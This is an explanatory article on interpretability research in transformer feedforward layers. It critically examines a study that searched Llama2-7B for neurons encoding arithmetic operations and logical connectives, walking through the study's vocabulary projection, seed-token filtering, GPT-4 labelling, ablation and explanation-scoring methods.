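# Searching transformer feedforward layers for neurons that encode arithmetic operations, logical connectives and numeric concepts

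## Feedforward neurons and the claim that one encodes a concept

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text. Many of its parameters are in feedforward layers, each made up of thousands of units called neurons. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of what a trained network computes based on its internals, have long looked for neurons that stand for a single idea a person could name. In arithmetic, such ideas include addition, division, percentages and "therefore". *An Investigation of Neuron Activation as a Unified Lens* (Rai and Yao, 2024) searches Llama2-7B for neurons belonging to seven concepts of this kind. Whether any of them should be called a "concept neuron" depends on what a neuron does mechanically and what people mean when they say it encodes something.

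### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

The model splits its input into tokens, which are words, parts of words, numerals and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary (32,000 entries in Llama2). It looks up a vector for each token and passes these vectors through a series of layers. In Llama2-7B, each vector is 4,096 numbers long and there are 32 layers.

Each layer has two parts. Attention moves information between positions, so that the vector at the equals sign in "226 − 68 =" can take in the two numbers before it. The feedforward part then works on every position separately. Neither part overwrites the vector it receives. Each computes an update and adds it, which Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, write as

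$$h^{l} = h^{l-1} + a^{l} + f^{l},$$

where $h^{l}$ is a token's vector after layer $l$, $a^{l}$ the attention output and $f^{l}$ the feedforward output. This running vector is the residual stream.

After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the final position by an output matrix with one row per vocabulary token. This gives each token a score, or logit, and a softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. Each layer only adds to the residual stream, so the final scores are a sum of contributions from all the components, apart from a rescaling step that most analyses leave out. It is therefore meaningful to ask how much one neuron contributed to a token's score.

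### What one neuron does

In its plain form the feedforward layer is a sum over its neurons:

$$\mathrm{FF}(x) = \sum_{j} f(x \cdot k_j)\, v_j = \sum_j m_j v_j .$$

Here $x$ is the residual stream at one position, $k_j$ is the input weights of neuron $j$, and $f$ is a nonlinear function such as ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The dot product $x \cdot k_j$ is large when the stream points in the direction of $k_j$, so the input weights determine which inputs activate the neuron. The output of $f$ is the activation $m_j$. The layer multiplies the value vector $v_j$ by this activation and adds the product to the stream.

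Training fixes $k_j$ and $v_j$. Only $m_j$ changes from token to token, so the neuron always adds a multiple of the same value vector, $v_j$.

Papers define "neuron" differently. Rai and Yao use the word for the value vector, while Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, use it for the activation. A survey by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, defines it as the pair of input weights and value vector, and *Calibrated concept profiles* (2026) treats it as a unit that takes in the residual stream and outputs one number. These are all parts of the same object, but a claim about the value vector concerns weights, while a claim about the activation concerns behaviour on particular inputs. Below, "neuron" means the whole unit.

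Llama models use a gated version of the layer, which goes back to Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*. It has three weight matrices where the plain layer has two. In the Llama code they are the gate, up and down projections, and for neuron $j$ they supply a gate vector $g_j$, an up vector $u_j$ and the value vector $v_j$:

$$m_j = \mathrm{Swish}(x \cdot g_j)\,(x \cdot u_j), \qquad \mathrm{FF}(x) = \sum_j m_j v_j, \qquad \mathrm{Swish}(z) = \frac{z}{1+e^{-z}} .$$

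Shazeer found that this variant, SwiGLU, predicted held-out text better than the plain ReLU layer at equal size, but offered no explanation. It has since become standard, and *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) lists Llama 3, DeepSeek-V2, Qwen 3 and Kimi K2 among the models that use it. Rai and Yao gave the plain formula for Llama2-7B, although that model is gated. The output of a gated layer is still a sum over value vectors, and Nikankin and colleagues explicitly apply this reading to Llama3. However, a neuron's activation, which is never negative in a ReLU layer, can have either sign in a gated one.

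A ReLU activation is zero or positive, but a gated activation can be strongly negative. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2025) points out that this happens when $x \cdot g_j$ is large and positive while $x \cdot u_j$ is large and negative, so the layer subtracts the value vector. Swish also dips slightly below zero for weakly negative inputs, which can change the sign too, but with a smaller effect. One neuron can therefore promote a set of words in one context and suppress the same words in another.

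### A worked example

Suppose a model has a residual stream of two numbers, a plain ReLU layer with three neurons, and a vocabulary of "plus", "minus" and "dog". The output matrix has the rows (0, 2) for "plus", (2, 0) for "minus" and (1, 1) for "dog". At some position the stream is $x = (2, 1)$. Multiplying $x$ by the output matrix gives logits of 2 for "plus", 4 for "minus" and 3 for "dog", so "minus" has the highest logit at this stage.

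| Neuron | Input weights | $x \cdot k$ | Activation | Value vector | Added to "plus" | Added to "minus" | Added to "dog" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 2 | 2 | (−1, 2) | +8 | −4 | +2 |
| 2 | (−1, 3) | 1 | 1 | (1, 0) | 0 | +2 | +1 |
| 3 | (−1, 1) | −1 | 0 | (0, −3) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The layer's output is $2(-1, 2) + 1(1, 0) + 0 = (-1, 4)$. Adding it to the stream gives $(1, 5)$, and the logits become 10, 2 and 6. The probability of "plus" rises from about 9% to about 98%, and neuron 1 causes nearly all of the increase.

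The last three columns come from multiplying each value vector by the output matrix and then by the activation. Leaving out the activation gives the vocabulary projection, also known as the logit lens. For neuron 1 it is (4, −2, 1), so "plus" is its top token. For neuron 3 it is (−6, 0, −3), which still ranks the vocabulary even though the neuron contributed nothing in this example. The projection describes what a neuron would add if it were active, and it takes little compute because it needs no input text. It relies on the assumption that intermediate layers use the same coordinates as the output matrix, which often fails in early layers.

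If neuron 1 is instead gated, with gate vector (1, 0) and up vector (1, −3), the gate gives Swish(2) ≈ 1.76 and the up vector gives −1, so the activation is their product, −1.76. The value vector is still (−1, 2) and its top token is still "plus", but the neuron now lowers the logit of "plus" by about 7.

Flipping the signs of both the up vector and the value vector does not change a gated neuron's behaviour, a symmetry that Gerstner and Schütze use to simplify their classification. But the flip reverses the token ranking in the vocabulary projection. Which tokens appear at the top is therefore partly an accident of training, and a list of top tokens has a definite meaning only together with the sign of the activation.

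Neurons have labels such as L21N7027, which refers to neuron 7027 in layer 21. Its value vector is row 7027 of that layer's output weights. Llama2-7B has 11,008 neurons in each layer, about 352,000 in all. The top tokens of L21N7027 include "+", "plus", "&", "and", and characters for "and" in Chinese, Japanese and Korean. Rai and Yao had GPT-4 judge such lists, and it assigned this neuron to addition. Some newer work adds the sign of the activation to the label. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), L21/N4920- refers to a neuron when its activation is negative, so one neuron can have two descriptions.

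### Where the idea came from

Two papers by Mor Geva and coauthors supplied the vocabulary and much of the method. Both are now dated because they studied small models with ungated layers and relied mostly on hand labelling.

Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) observed in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* that feedforward layers hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters, yet hardly anyone had studied their function. They proposed reading the layer as a memory, in which the input weights are keys that each match a pattern in the text and the value vectors are what the memory returns.

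To test the keys, they randomly chose 10 neurons from each layer of a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text, 160 in total. For each neuron, they computed the activation on every prefix of every sentence in the training data and kept the 25 prefixes with the highest activations. Graduate students in language processing then looked for patterns that recurred in at least three of the 25. They found at least one pattern for every neuron, and the patterns covered 65% to 80% of the prefixes. Patterns in the lower layers were mostly shallow. For example, one layer-1 neuron activated most strongly on text ending in "substitutes". Patterns in the higher layers were more often about meaning, as with a layer-16 neuron for television shows.

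These numbers support the idea of one concept per neuron less than they first appear to. The students identified an average of 3.6 patterns per neuron. Only one student labelled each neuron, so we don't know whether a second would have agreed. The top 25 prefixes also don't show what a neuron does at ordinary activation levels.

The link between keys and values was weaker still. Geva and colleagues compared each value vector's top token with the word that followed the neuron's strongest prefix. The two almost never matched in layers 1 to 10. From layer 11 the match rate rose to 3.5%, which is still low but far above the 0.0004% expected from a random guess. Single neurons also did not usually determine the layer's output. A typical input activated between 10% and 50% of a layer's 4,096 neurons, and in at least 68% of examples the layer's top token differed from that of every individual neuron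 in it.

In the second paper, *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space* (2022), Geva, Caciularu and colleagues turned to the value vectors $v_j$. They wrote a neuron's effect on the score of a word $w$ as the product of a static score $e_w \cdot v_j$, where $e_w$ is the word's row in the output matrix, and the activation $m_j$, which depends on the input. The neuron multiplies the unnormalised probability of $w$ by $\exp(m_j\, e_w \cdot v_j)$. Sorting the vocabulary by the static score gives the neuron's list of top tokens.

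Annotators again examined 10 random neurons per layer, this time in the Wikipedia model and the 12-layer GPT-2. They looked at the top 30 tokens for each neuron and marked any pattern shared by at least four. Unlike the earlier annotation of keys, this study included a control, random vectors with the same mean and spread as the real ones. Annotators could attach a concept to 55.1% of the top tokens for real value vectors and 22.7% for random vectors in the Wikipedia model, and to 37% and 16% in GPT-2. The control matters because it measures how readily people find a theme in a meaningless list. Much of what they found in the random lists was names. For semantic themes in GPT-2, the relative gap was wider, at 24.9% of tokens against 4%.

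Geva and colleagues also intervened on 10 GPT-2 value vectors whose top tokens suggested safe or polite language. They fixed the activations at 3, which reduced the toxicity of the generated text by 47% but made text prediction somewhat worse. This is causal evidence that forcing such a neuron on changes the wording of the output, but it does not show that the model normally uses those neurons to regulate its politeness.

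The key-value reading has held up as a description of feedforward layers, and Zhang and colleagues still use it to introduce them in their survey. The title of *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compares it favourably with a newer tool. A sparse autoencoder is a separately trained network that re-expresses a model's activations as a larger set of features, few of which are active at once.

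### Three things "encodes addition" can mean

The claim that a neuron encodes addition can be about response, promotion or computation. Response means that the neuron's activation is high when the input involves addition and low otherwise. Promotion means that the neuron makes words such as "plus" and "sum" more likely in the output. Computation means that the neuron helps the model get from 14 and 23 to 37. The three are easy to confuse because they go together in a person doing arithmetic.

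They need not occur together in a network. The following example uses three invented neurons and the text "Ann had 14 apples and bought 23 more. 14 + 23 =".

- Neuron A is active at "more" and at "+", and in other texts wherever quantities are being combined. Its value vector favours commas and full stops, and switching it off leaves the answer at 37. The response claim is true of it and the other two are false.
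- Neuron B is active at "and", here as in "salt and pepper". Its top tokens are "plus", "+" and "sum", and it does make them likelier as the next word. It plays no part in working out 37, and its activation does not track addition. Only the promotion claim holds.
- Neuron C is active at the equals sign whenever the result lies between 30 and 40, after "50 − 13 =" just as after "14 + 23 =". It raises the numerals from 30 to 40. Without it the model would more often get this sum wrong, so the computation claim holds, yet there is not one addition word in its projection and it does not distinguish addition from subtraction.

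Neuron C resembles a neuron that Nikankin and colleagues describe in layer 24 of Llama3-8B. That neuron is strongly active on subtraction prompts whose result falls between 150 and 180, and it also promotes numbers in that range in the output. A search for neurons whose top tokens include "minus" would probably miss it. Nikankin and colleagues also found neurons that depend on only one of the two operands. The value vectors of these neurons often carry information for later layers rather than numerals for the answer, so projecting them onto the vocabulary can miss the neurons' contribution altogether.

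The difference between what a neuron responds to and what it promotes is also visible in the weights. Gerstner and Schütze measured the cosine similarity between each neuron's up vector and its value vector in 12 models, including Llama2-7B. A similarity near 1 means the neuron adds more of a direction it detects (they call this enrichment), and a similarity near −1 means it removes that direction (depletion). The median was positive in the early layers of every model and negative in the last ones. A depletion neuron for addition would respond to addition and make addition words less likely. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) draws the same distinction for sparse autoencoder features, sorting them by whether they mainly analyse the input or affect the output, and uses it to select features for steering.

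Each claim needs different evidence. Showing that a neuron responds to a concept requires a set of inputs with and without the concept and a rule for turning activations into a verdict, which is how *Calibrated concept profiles* defines a reading of a neuron. Evidence that a neuron promotes a concept starts with its vocabulary projection, together with its activation and the activation's sign. Neither kind of evidence establishes that the neuron helps compute the sum. Zhang and colleagues warn that a high activation does not guarantee causal necessity, since a later layer may cancel the contribution, and Rai and colleagues class explanations from vocabulary projection as correlational. Testing the computation claim requires intervening on the neuron.

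### Causal tests

Ablation means disabling a component and measuring what changes. The simplest version for a neuron sets its activation to zero. Mean ablation sets the activation to its average over many prompts. Noise ablation adds random numbers to the activation or, in Rai and Yao's experiment, to the value vector.

The choice matters because disabling part of a model may put it in a state that never occurred in training, and its accuracy may fall for that reason alone. Rai and colleagues consider zero and noise ablation the less reliable options. Mean ablation is safer but can still put the model in such a state. For example, if a component's normal activations lie on a circle, their mean lies at the centre, where no normal activation falls.

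Activation patching avoids much of this by borrowing a real activation from another run. Nikankin and colleagues ran a prompt such as "226 − 68 =" and replaced one component's activation with the one it has on a different prompt, say "21 + 17 =". With $r$ as the answer to the original prompt and $r'$ as the answer to the other one, they scored the effect as the average of two relative changes, the rise in the probability of $r'$ and the fall in the probability of $r$. This simplifies to

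$$E = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{P^*(r')}{P(r')} + \frac{P(r)}{P^*(r)}\right) - 1,$$

where $P$ and $P^*$ are the probabilities before and after the replacement. The score is high when the patch pulls the model away from 158 and towards 38.

These experiments can test whether a set of neurons is necessary for a behaviour, meaning that removing the set destroys the behaviour, or sufficient, meaning that the behaviour survives when the other neurons under test are removed. Patching a foreign activation into a normal run tests necessity, while restoring a normal activation in a disturbed run tests sufficiency. A set can pass one test and fail the other. If two neurons do the same job, neither is necessary, because either can do it alone. A neuron can also be necessary while contributing only a small part of what the answer requires.

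In practice both properties come in degrees, and faithfulness is the usual measure for sufficiency. Nikankin and colleagues define it for a chosen set of components $c$ as

$$F(c) = \frac{NL(c) - NL(\emptyset)}{NL(M) - NL(\emptyset)} .$$

$NL$ is the logit of the correct answer divided by the highest logit of any token. $NL(c)$ is its value when everything outside $c$ is mean-ablated, $NL(\emptyset)$ is its value when everything is mean-ablated, and $NL(M)$ is its value in the intact model, which is 1 on prompts that the model gets right. If $NL(\emptyset)$ is 0.2, $NL(c)$ is 0.92 and $NL(M)$ is 1, faithfulness is (0.92 − 0.2) / (1 − 0.2), or 0.9. Keeping only $c$ then preserves 90% of the difference in normalised logit between the intact and fully ablated models, but the model may not answer 90% of the prompts correctly.

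Whether a set of neurons is sufficient for a task always depends on which other components are left intact. When Nikankin and colleagues tested small sets of neurons, they ablated the other neurons only in the middle and late layers, and kept the early feedforward layers and the important attention heads intact. A high score in this test means that the chosen neurons can replace the full set of neurons in their own layers when the rest of the network still provides their input.

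Necessity has a different weakness, because a neuron can be necessary for an operation without being specific to it. For example, a neuron that marks the position after an equals sign could be necessary for every addition, subtraction and division the model does without encoding any of them.

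## Searching for neurons by the words they promote

Rai and Yao collected the neurons that were most active while Llama2-7B worked through maths problems, kept those whose most promoted tokens included words such as "plus" or "therefore", and used GPT-4 to identify which of these neurons belonged to a concept.

Researchers automated the work because there are too many neurons to label by hand. The graduate students who annotated value vectors for Geva and colleagues spent an average of 8.5 minutes on each. At that rate, one person would need about 50,000 hours, or 25 years of full-time work, to label the roughly 352,000 in Llama2-7B.

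### Collecting candidates

Rai and Yao drew 20 problems at random from GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems that take two to eight steps of basic arithmetic. They prompted the model with worked examples so that it would write out its reasoning. For each token it generated, they recorded the neurons with the largest activations in each layer.

```
candidates = empty set
for each of the 20 problems:
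    for each token the model generates:
        for each of the 32 layers:
            find the T = 20 neurons with the largest activations
            add them to candidates
```

This took six to seven hours on one graphics processor. Twenty neurons are 0.18% of a layer, and each generated token adds at most 640 neurons to the set across all layers. The set grows as the model generates more tokens, but Rai and Yao do not report its final size.

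A neuron is selected if it reaches the top 20 even once, whether at a plus sign, a comma or a name. A neuron that is strongly active on almost every token is therefore selected as easily as one that is active only on sums. This is acceptable in a first pass if later steps remove such neurons. Wrongly leaving a neuron out is worse, because no later step can restore it.

Rai and Yao's method will miss some neurons because 20 word problems never require them, and others because it ranks neurons by activation alone. What a neuron adds to the residual stream also depends on the length of its value vector, so Geva and colleagues ranked neurons by absolute activation times that length. Suppose one neuron has an activation of 3 and a value vector of length 0.5, while another has an activation of −2 and a value vector of length 1. The second changes the stream more, by 2 compared with 1.5, but Rai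 and Yao's rule ranks the first higher.

The rule also excludes every neuron that works through negative activations, which are common in a gated model like Llama2-7B. Researchers have since found an addition neuron whose activations are always negative, so this step could never select it. One advantage of keeping only large positive activations is that the direction of a neuron's effect is known. When a neuron qualified, the layer was adding its value vector and so raising the scores of its top tokens.

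The loop covers only generated tokens, so a neuron that is active while the model reads "bought 23 more" in the question, but not afterwards, does not become a candidate. Much of the generated text was probably wrong. Llama2-7B solves 16.83% of the GSM8K test problems when given worked examples, which suggests three or four correct solutions out of 20, and Rai and Yao mention no step that discards the failures. A failed solution can still contain correct sums, but the recordings probably come mostly from failed attempts, and the model may work differently when it succeeds.

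The 20 problems come from the GSM8K test set, which Rai and Yao later use to measure accuracy with the neurons disabled. In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) advise researchers not to score an explanation on the data that produced it. The overlap probably didn't change the results much, since the test set has 1,319 problems, but Rai and Yao could easily have avoided it by taking the 20 problems from GSM8K's training set, which is several times larger.

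### Filtering with seed tokens

Asking GPT-4 about every candidate would have been expensive, since seven concepts and, say, 50,000 candidates would require 350,000 queries. Rai and Yao needed only about 1,300 because they first discarded neurons that looked irrelevant. For each concept, they wrote a short list of seed tokens, the words and symbols they expected a neuron for that concept to promote.

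| Concept | Seed tokens |
|---|---|
| Logical connectors | first, so, meaning, therefore, then, next, hence |
| Addition | add, addition, +, sum, plus |
| Subtraction | subtract, -, minus, sub |
| Multiplication | multiply, product, times, mult, \*, x |
| Division | divide, division, div, /, % |
| Equals | =, total, equals, equal, equivalent |
| Calculation | formula, equation, calculation, algorithm, expression, computation |

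They then projected each candidate neuron's value vector onto the vocabulary and took the top 20 tokens. They passed a neuron to GPT-4 only if at least two of its 20 tokens were seeds.

```
for each concept, with its seed tokens:
    labelled = empty set
    for each neuron in candidates:
        top = the P = 20 highest-scoring tokens in the
              vocabulary projection of its value vector
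        if top contains at least F = 2 of the seeds:
            if GPT-4 answers yes for (top, concept):
                add the neuron to labelled
```

Two out of 20 is stricter than it may sound. If a neuron's top tokens were a random draw from the 32,000 in the vocabulary, the chance of getting at least two of the five addition seeds would be about

$$\binom{5}{2}\left(\frac{20}{32{,}000}\right)^2 \approx 4 \times 10^{-6},$$

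which comes to one or two neurons in the whole model. The true figure would be somewhat higher, because the vocabulary has several entries for the same word, with and without a capital or a leading space. So pure luck is not a serious worry. The trouble is that top tokens are not a random draw. Related words tend to have similar rows in the output matrix, and a value vector that points towards "sum" will often point towards "plus" and "total" as well, whatever the neuron is for.

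Several of the seeds are also ambiguous. An "x" can be a variable, "/" occurs in dates and web addresses, "sub" is a prefix, and "first", "then" and "next" can give the order of events without implying an inference. A neuron for the sequence of events in a story could easily pass the filter for logical connectors. Rai and Yao relied on GPT-4 to reject cases like this.

The search cannot recover neurons that the filter removes. None of the lists contains a numeral, so the filter rejects a neuron that promotes the digits of the answer, like the one Nikankin and colleagues found for results between 150 and 180, however much it contributes to the sum. It also rejects a neuron whose top tokens are "increase", "altogether" and "combined", or one that promotes the words for addition only in Chinese. Seed words ranked below the top 20 tokens are not counted.

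### The question for GPT-4

Rai and Yao give GPT-4 the 20 tokens, tell it that a neuron in a language model promotes these words, and ask whether the neuron is promoting the named concept. GPT-4 must answer yes or no before explaining, so it cannot use the explanation to reach its answer. Rai and Yao nevertheless found that requesting an explanation made the answers more precise.

The prompt doesn't include Rai and Yao's list of seed words, but the seeds still influence GPT-4's output indirectly, because the filter ensures that every set of tokens GPT-4 receives contains at least two of them.

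The question is leading because it names one concept and offers no alternative, so GPT-4 cannot answer that the words fit another concept better. It also doesn't ask whether the concept covers most of the tokens or only a few. L27N10751, one of the neurons under addition, has "minus" and "-" among its top tokens along with "plus" and "+".

GPT-4 rejected most of the lists. It labelled 113 neurons in about 1,300 queries, an acceptance rate of roughly 9%. But when most lists don't fit their concept, even a low rate of false acceptances can produce a fair number of bad labels. Suppose that 80 of the 1,300 lists fitted their concept and that GPT-4 accepted all of these, plus 3% of the other 1,220. About 37 of its labels would then be wrong, nearly a third of the total. Rai and Yao did not measure how often GPT-4 accepts a list that doesn't fit, so the real proportion of wrong labels is unknown.

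### L21N7027 from start to finish

Rai and Yao's main example is the neuron L21N7027. To become a candidate, it had to have one of the 20 largest activations in layer 21 for at least one token that the model generated. The token did not have to be a plus sign, and the model did not have to be adding at the time.

Rai and Yao list nine of the top tokens in the neuron's vocabulary projection: "+", which appears twice, "plus", "&", "and", "AND", the Chinese 与, the Korean 과 and the Japanese と. The two plus signs are presumably separate vocabulary entries, one with a leading space. The list includes two of the five addition seeds, "+" and "plus", which is exactly the number required. A table in the same paper also gives "add" for this neuron, which would make three.

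Rai and Yao then gave GPT-4 the top 20 tokens and asked whether the neuron was promoting arithmetic addition. GPT-4 said yes, so L21N7027 was classified as an addition neuron. They call this classification reasonable, noting that the neuron groups tokens that express the same idea in different languages.

Six of the nine tokens, however, mean "and". The Chinese, Japanese and Korean ones are the ordinary words for joining two nouns, and none is the usual name for the plus sign in its language. An annotator who saw this list without a suggested concept might well have labelled it "words for 'and'", counting the plus sign as another way of joining things. Both descriptions fit the tokens, but the broader one covers more of them. Rai and Yao had no concept for plain conjunction, and "and" is not a seed for logical connectors, so their procedure did not test the broader description.

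The label could still be right. A neuron might promote "and" in a recipe and the plus sign in a sum, depending on what the rest of the model contributes. The top tokens alone cannot show whether it does, and neither can GPT-4's judgment, which was based only on those tokens.

### The manual check

The 113 labelled neurons are about one in 3,100 of Llama2-7B's feedforward neurons. Rai and Yao write that they checked the results by hand and had no objections, and they describe GPT-4 as highly effective at the task. They give no further details of the check.

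Agreeing with a label is easier than coming up with it. Once someone has suggested "addition", a list with "+" and "plus" near the top looks convincing, and the "and"s seem to support it. A blind check would have included decoys, such as real neurons paired with the wrong concept, without telling the reviewers which were which. Geva and colleagues had used random vectors as a broadly similar control two years earlier.

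The check also covered only the neurons that GPT-4 had accepted, so it doesn't show how many the search missed. Estimating that would require labelling a sample of the rejected neurons. A random sample from the whole model would be inefficient because nearly all of its neurons would be irrelevant, but the candidates with exactly one seed token are an obvious place to look. Even at 8.5 minutes each, labelling 200 of them would take one person about 28 hours. The 113 neurons are those that passed four successive filters, so without such an estimate, a low count for a concept may only mean that its seed list was poor.

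### How later studies score labels

Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, tested labels made from similar material. They gave GPT-4o mini the 50 highest and 50 lowest tokens in a neuron's vocabulary projection and let it describe the neuron freely, without a suggested concept to agree with. They did this for 2,560 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, 80 from each layer, and scored the descriptions against the neurons' behavior.

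For the input test, another language model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, read each description and wrote five sentences that should activate the neuron and five that should not. Each sentence's score was the neuron's highest activation in it, and the description passed if the first five sentences had a higher average score than the other five. Descriptions from the vocabulary projection passed 71.2% of the time. Descriptions that GPT-4o mini wrote from passages that strongly activate the neuron passed 85.6% of the time.

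A description unrelated to its neuron should pass this test about half the time. A pass rate of 71.2% is what we would expect if about 42% of the descriptions were right and the rest passed half the time. This is better than chance, but it is a poor basis for assuming that a neuron with addition words at the top of its projection will be active when the input involves addition. Rai and Yao rely on something close to this assumption when they use their labels to interpret which prompts activate which neurons.

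The output test is closer to what a vocabulary projection measures. Gur-Arieh and colleagues forced the neuron's activation to a high value while the model wrote text, did the same for two other random neurons, and asked GPT-4o mini which of the three sets of text matched the description. Guessing would succeed a third of the time. Descriptions from projections did better than descriptions from activating passages, but for units in feedforward layers even the best methods reached only 45% to 50%. Raising a single neuron's activation may change the text too little for a judge to notice. The projection method was also weaker in early layers, and it works poorly for functions that are hard to put into words, such as marking a position in the text.

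A description can pass the input test and still be too broad or too narrow. Oikarinen and colleagues examined this problem for 18 ways of scoring a label against a neuron's activations. For example, suppose a neuron is active on only the first two of these six short texts: "12 + 5", "seven plus two", "12 − 5", "6 × 3", "salt and pepper" and "the dog slept".

| Label | Share of active texts that fit the label | Share of fitting texts that are active | Overlap |
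|---|---|---|---|
| Sums written with a plus sign | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Addition | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Arithmetic | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The last column shows the overlap, which is the number of texts that both fit the label and activate the neuron, divided by the number that do either. It is the only one of the three quantities that singles out the right label. Someone who inspects only the texts with the highest activations is measuring the first quantity, and will rate "arithmetic" as highly as "addition". The second quantity has the opposite fault, because a label that is too narrow gets the maximum score.

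To test the scoring methods, Oikarinen and colleagues deliberately made labels too narrow or too broad and checked whether the score fell. Five methods passed: correlation, cosine similarity, overlap, the F1 score (which balances the first two quantities in the table), and the area under the precision-recall curve. The difference in average activation between texts with and without the concept did not pass, and the input test of Gur-Arieh and colleagues is a comparison of this type. A neuron that responds to all addition will also activate on sentences about adding apples, so the overly narrow description "adding apples" would pass that test.

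A neuron with several themes also needs more than one label. In *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026) split each neuron's weight vectors into parts called vocabulary channels. They rotate the vector until a few tokens have extreme scores and the rest lie close to the average, with a penalty for moving too far from the original. They then mask those tokens and start again, 50 times for each vector. A language model describes each channel from its top tokens and passages that match it.

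Their input test resembles the earlier one but is stricter. It uses 40 matching and 40 neutral examples and requires the difference to be statistically significant at the 5% level. In two layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, 71% and 58% of the channel descriptions passed, compared with 46% and 47% in Gemma-2-2B-it. The random baseline passed 17% to 25% of the time, several times more often than the 5% level would suggest, so the pass rates alone make the results look better than they are.

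Avrahamy and colleagues also tried a simpler method on Gemma-2, repeatedly taking the top tokens of the unrotated vector and masking them. It did no better than chance. This is discouraging for plain lists of top tokens, although the input test concerned the neurons' gate vectors, while Rai and Yao projected value vectors.

Besides using activating examples, they removed individual channels from a neuron's weights, which weakened its response to the matching inputs while largely preserving its response to others. This is causal evidence about the neuron's own behaviour, which neither GPT-4's verdicts nor a test on generated sentences can provide. In direct comparisons, descriptions that combined all of a neuron's channels won two to three times as often as descriptions from activating text, though both descriptions in a comparison could still be poor.

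According to *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026), a more basic problem is that a scorer can sometimes do well without using the label. In a common test called fuzzing, a language model reads a label and some passages with marked tokens, and decides whether the marked tokens fit the label. Chen examined 1,001 stored runs of this test for 500 sparse autoencoder features in GPT-2 small. Because of the way the software builds the examples, the wrong ones had 3.6 marked tokens on average and the right ones 1.9. A rule that only counts marked tokens, and is given the number in the wrong examples, reached an accuracy of 0.969 (averaged over right and wrong examples), while the language models that read the labels reached 0.838. A version of the rule without that information still scored 0.902 on 500 further features, against 0.844 for the language models.

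Chen found a similar weakness in an older set of 400 GPT-2 XL neurons, for which OpenAI had published explanations by GPT-4. GPT-4's predictions of the neurons' activations from these explanations had a correlation of 0.160 with the real values. The files list the passages with the strongest activations first, and predictions from a rule based only on this order had a correlation of 0.227.

This does not prove that the language models took the shortcut. When Chen removed the telltale marks, the score of the one model tested this way did not change, and there was no sign that published rankings of features were wrong. But a high score on such data is weak evidence that a label is good unless it beats the score of the best rule that ignores the label. Scores can be informative when the test is built differently. On ordinary passages cut at random points, one commercial model's predictions had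 a correlation of 0.331 with the activations when it was given the right label, and 0.013 when it was given another feature's label.

Rai and Yao could have run the same kind of comparison for about the price of their original queries. They could have given GPT-4 the top 20 tokens of random vectors, using only lists that include two seeds, to measure how often it accepts a list that doesn't come from a neuron. They could also have swapped the concept names for real neurons to measure how much the concept suggested in the question affects the answer. If GPT-4 also accepted 9% of the random lists, its answers would add no evidence that these are concept neurons, and only the seed filter would support the labels.

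## The neurons found for operations, percentages and connectives

Rai and Yao searched Llama2-7B and later Llama3-8B, to see whether the result carried over. The table shows how many neurons they found for each concept in each model, with one example and some of its top tokens.

| Concept | Llama2-7B | Example | Llama3-8B | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical connectors | 65 | L11N3000: therefore, accordingly, donc | 54 | L11N10716: therefore, Therefore, thus |
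| Addition | 18 | L12N4814: added, addition, add | 20 | L17N11677: aggregate, cumulative, 合, Sum |
| Subtraction | 2 | L19N7900: -=, -, minus | 6 | L19N13312: subtract, Subtract, subtraction |
| Multiplication | 5 | L16N10193: multip, double, multiply | 6 | L17N1738: times, multiplied |
| Division | 2 | L20N10457: div, divided, division, ÷ | 8 | L17N1507: recip, reciprocal, Division |
| Equals | 6 | L14N7597: identical, difference, equal | 8 | L22N12005: =, =true, += |
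| Calculation | 14 | L11N815: equation, formula, diagram | 10 | L16N4877: formula, formulas, CALC |
| Sum of the rows | 112 | | 112 | |

Rai and Yao's text gives a total of 113 neurons for Llama2-7B, but the rows of their table add up to 112. Counting a neuron under two concepts can't explain the difference, because that would make the rows add up to more than the total.

For four of the concepts, Rai and Yao name every neuron they found in Llama2-7B. Those for subtraction are in layers 19 and 25, division in layers 20 and 26, multiplication in layers 16 to 22, and equality in layers 14 to 24. For the other three concepts they give only examples, which are in layers 10 to 12 for connectives, layers 7 to 15 for calculation, and layers 12, 21 and 27 for addition. The operation neurons they name in Llama3-8B are in layers 14 to 22. Almost none of the named neurons are in early layers, but that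 may be because the method relies on vocabulary projection, which often fails there.

The label L11N3000 occurs in both models, with "therefore" as a top token in one and "then" in the other. Neuron numbers don't correspond across separately trained models, so the match is either a coincidence or a copying error.

Some of the labels fit loosely. L14N7597 promotes "difference" as well as "identical", so "comparison" would suit it better than "equals". The top tokens of L11N815 could be things printed in a textbook. The top token of L14N8572, one of the division neurons in Llama3-8B, is "dividing", but it is followed by "este" and "imo", which are unrelated to division.

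### Why the counts are so unequal

The search found nine times as many neurons for addition as for subtraction in Llama2-7B. The difference could come from the model, the seed lists or the problems.

The filter required two seeds, so a longer seed list gives a neuron more ways to pass. The seven connective seeds form 21 pairs, the five addition seeds form 10 and the four subtraction seeds form 6. This may partly explain why connectives have the most neurons, but it can't be the whole explanation, because multiplication has 15 pairs and only 5 neurons.

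The prompt probably favoured connectives too. Its eight worked examples contain 29 reasoning steps, and 28 of them open with "First", "Then" or "So", which are all seeds. The sample solutions that Rai and Yao print follow the same format, so the search must have recorded activations at many points where the next word was a connective. A prompt in a different style might well have yielded fewer of these neurons.

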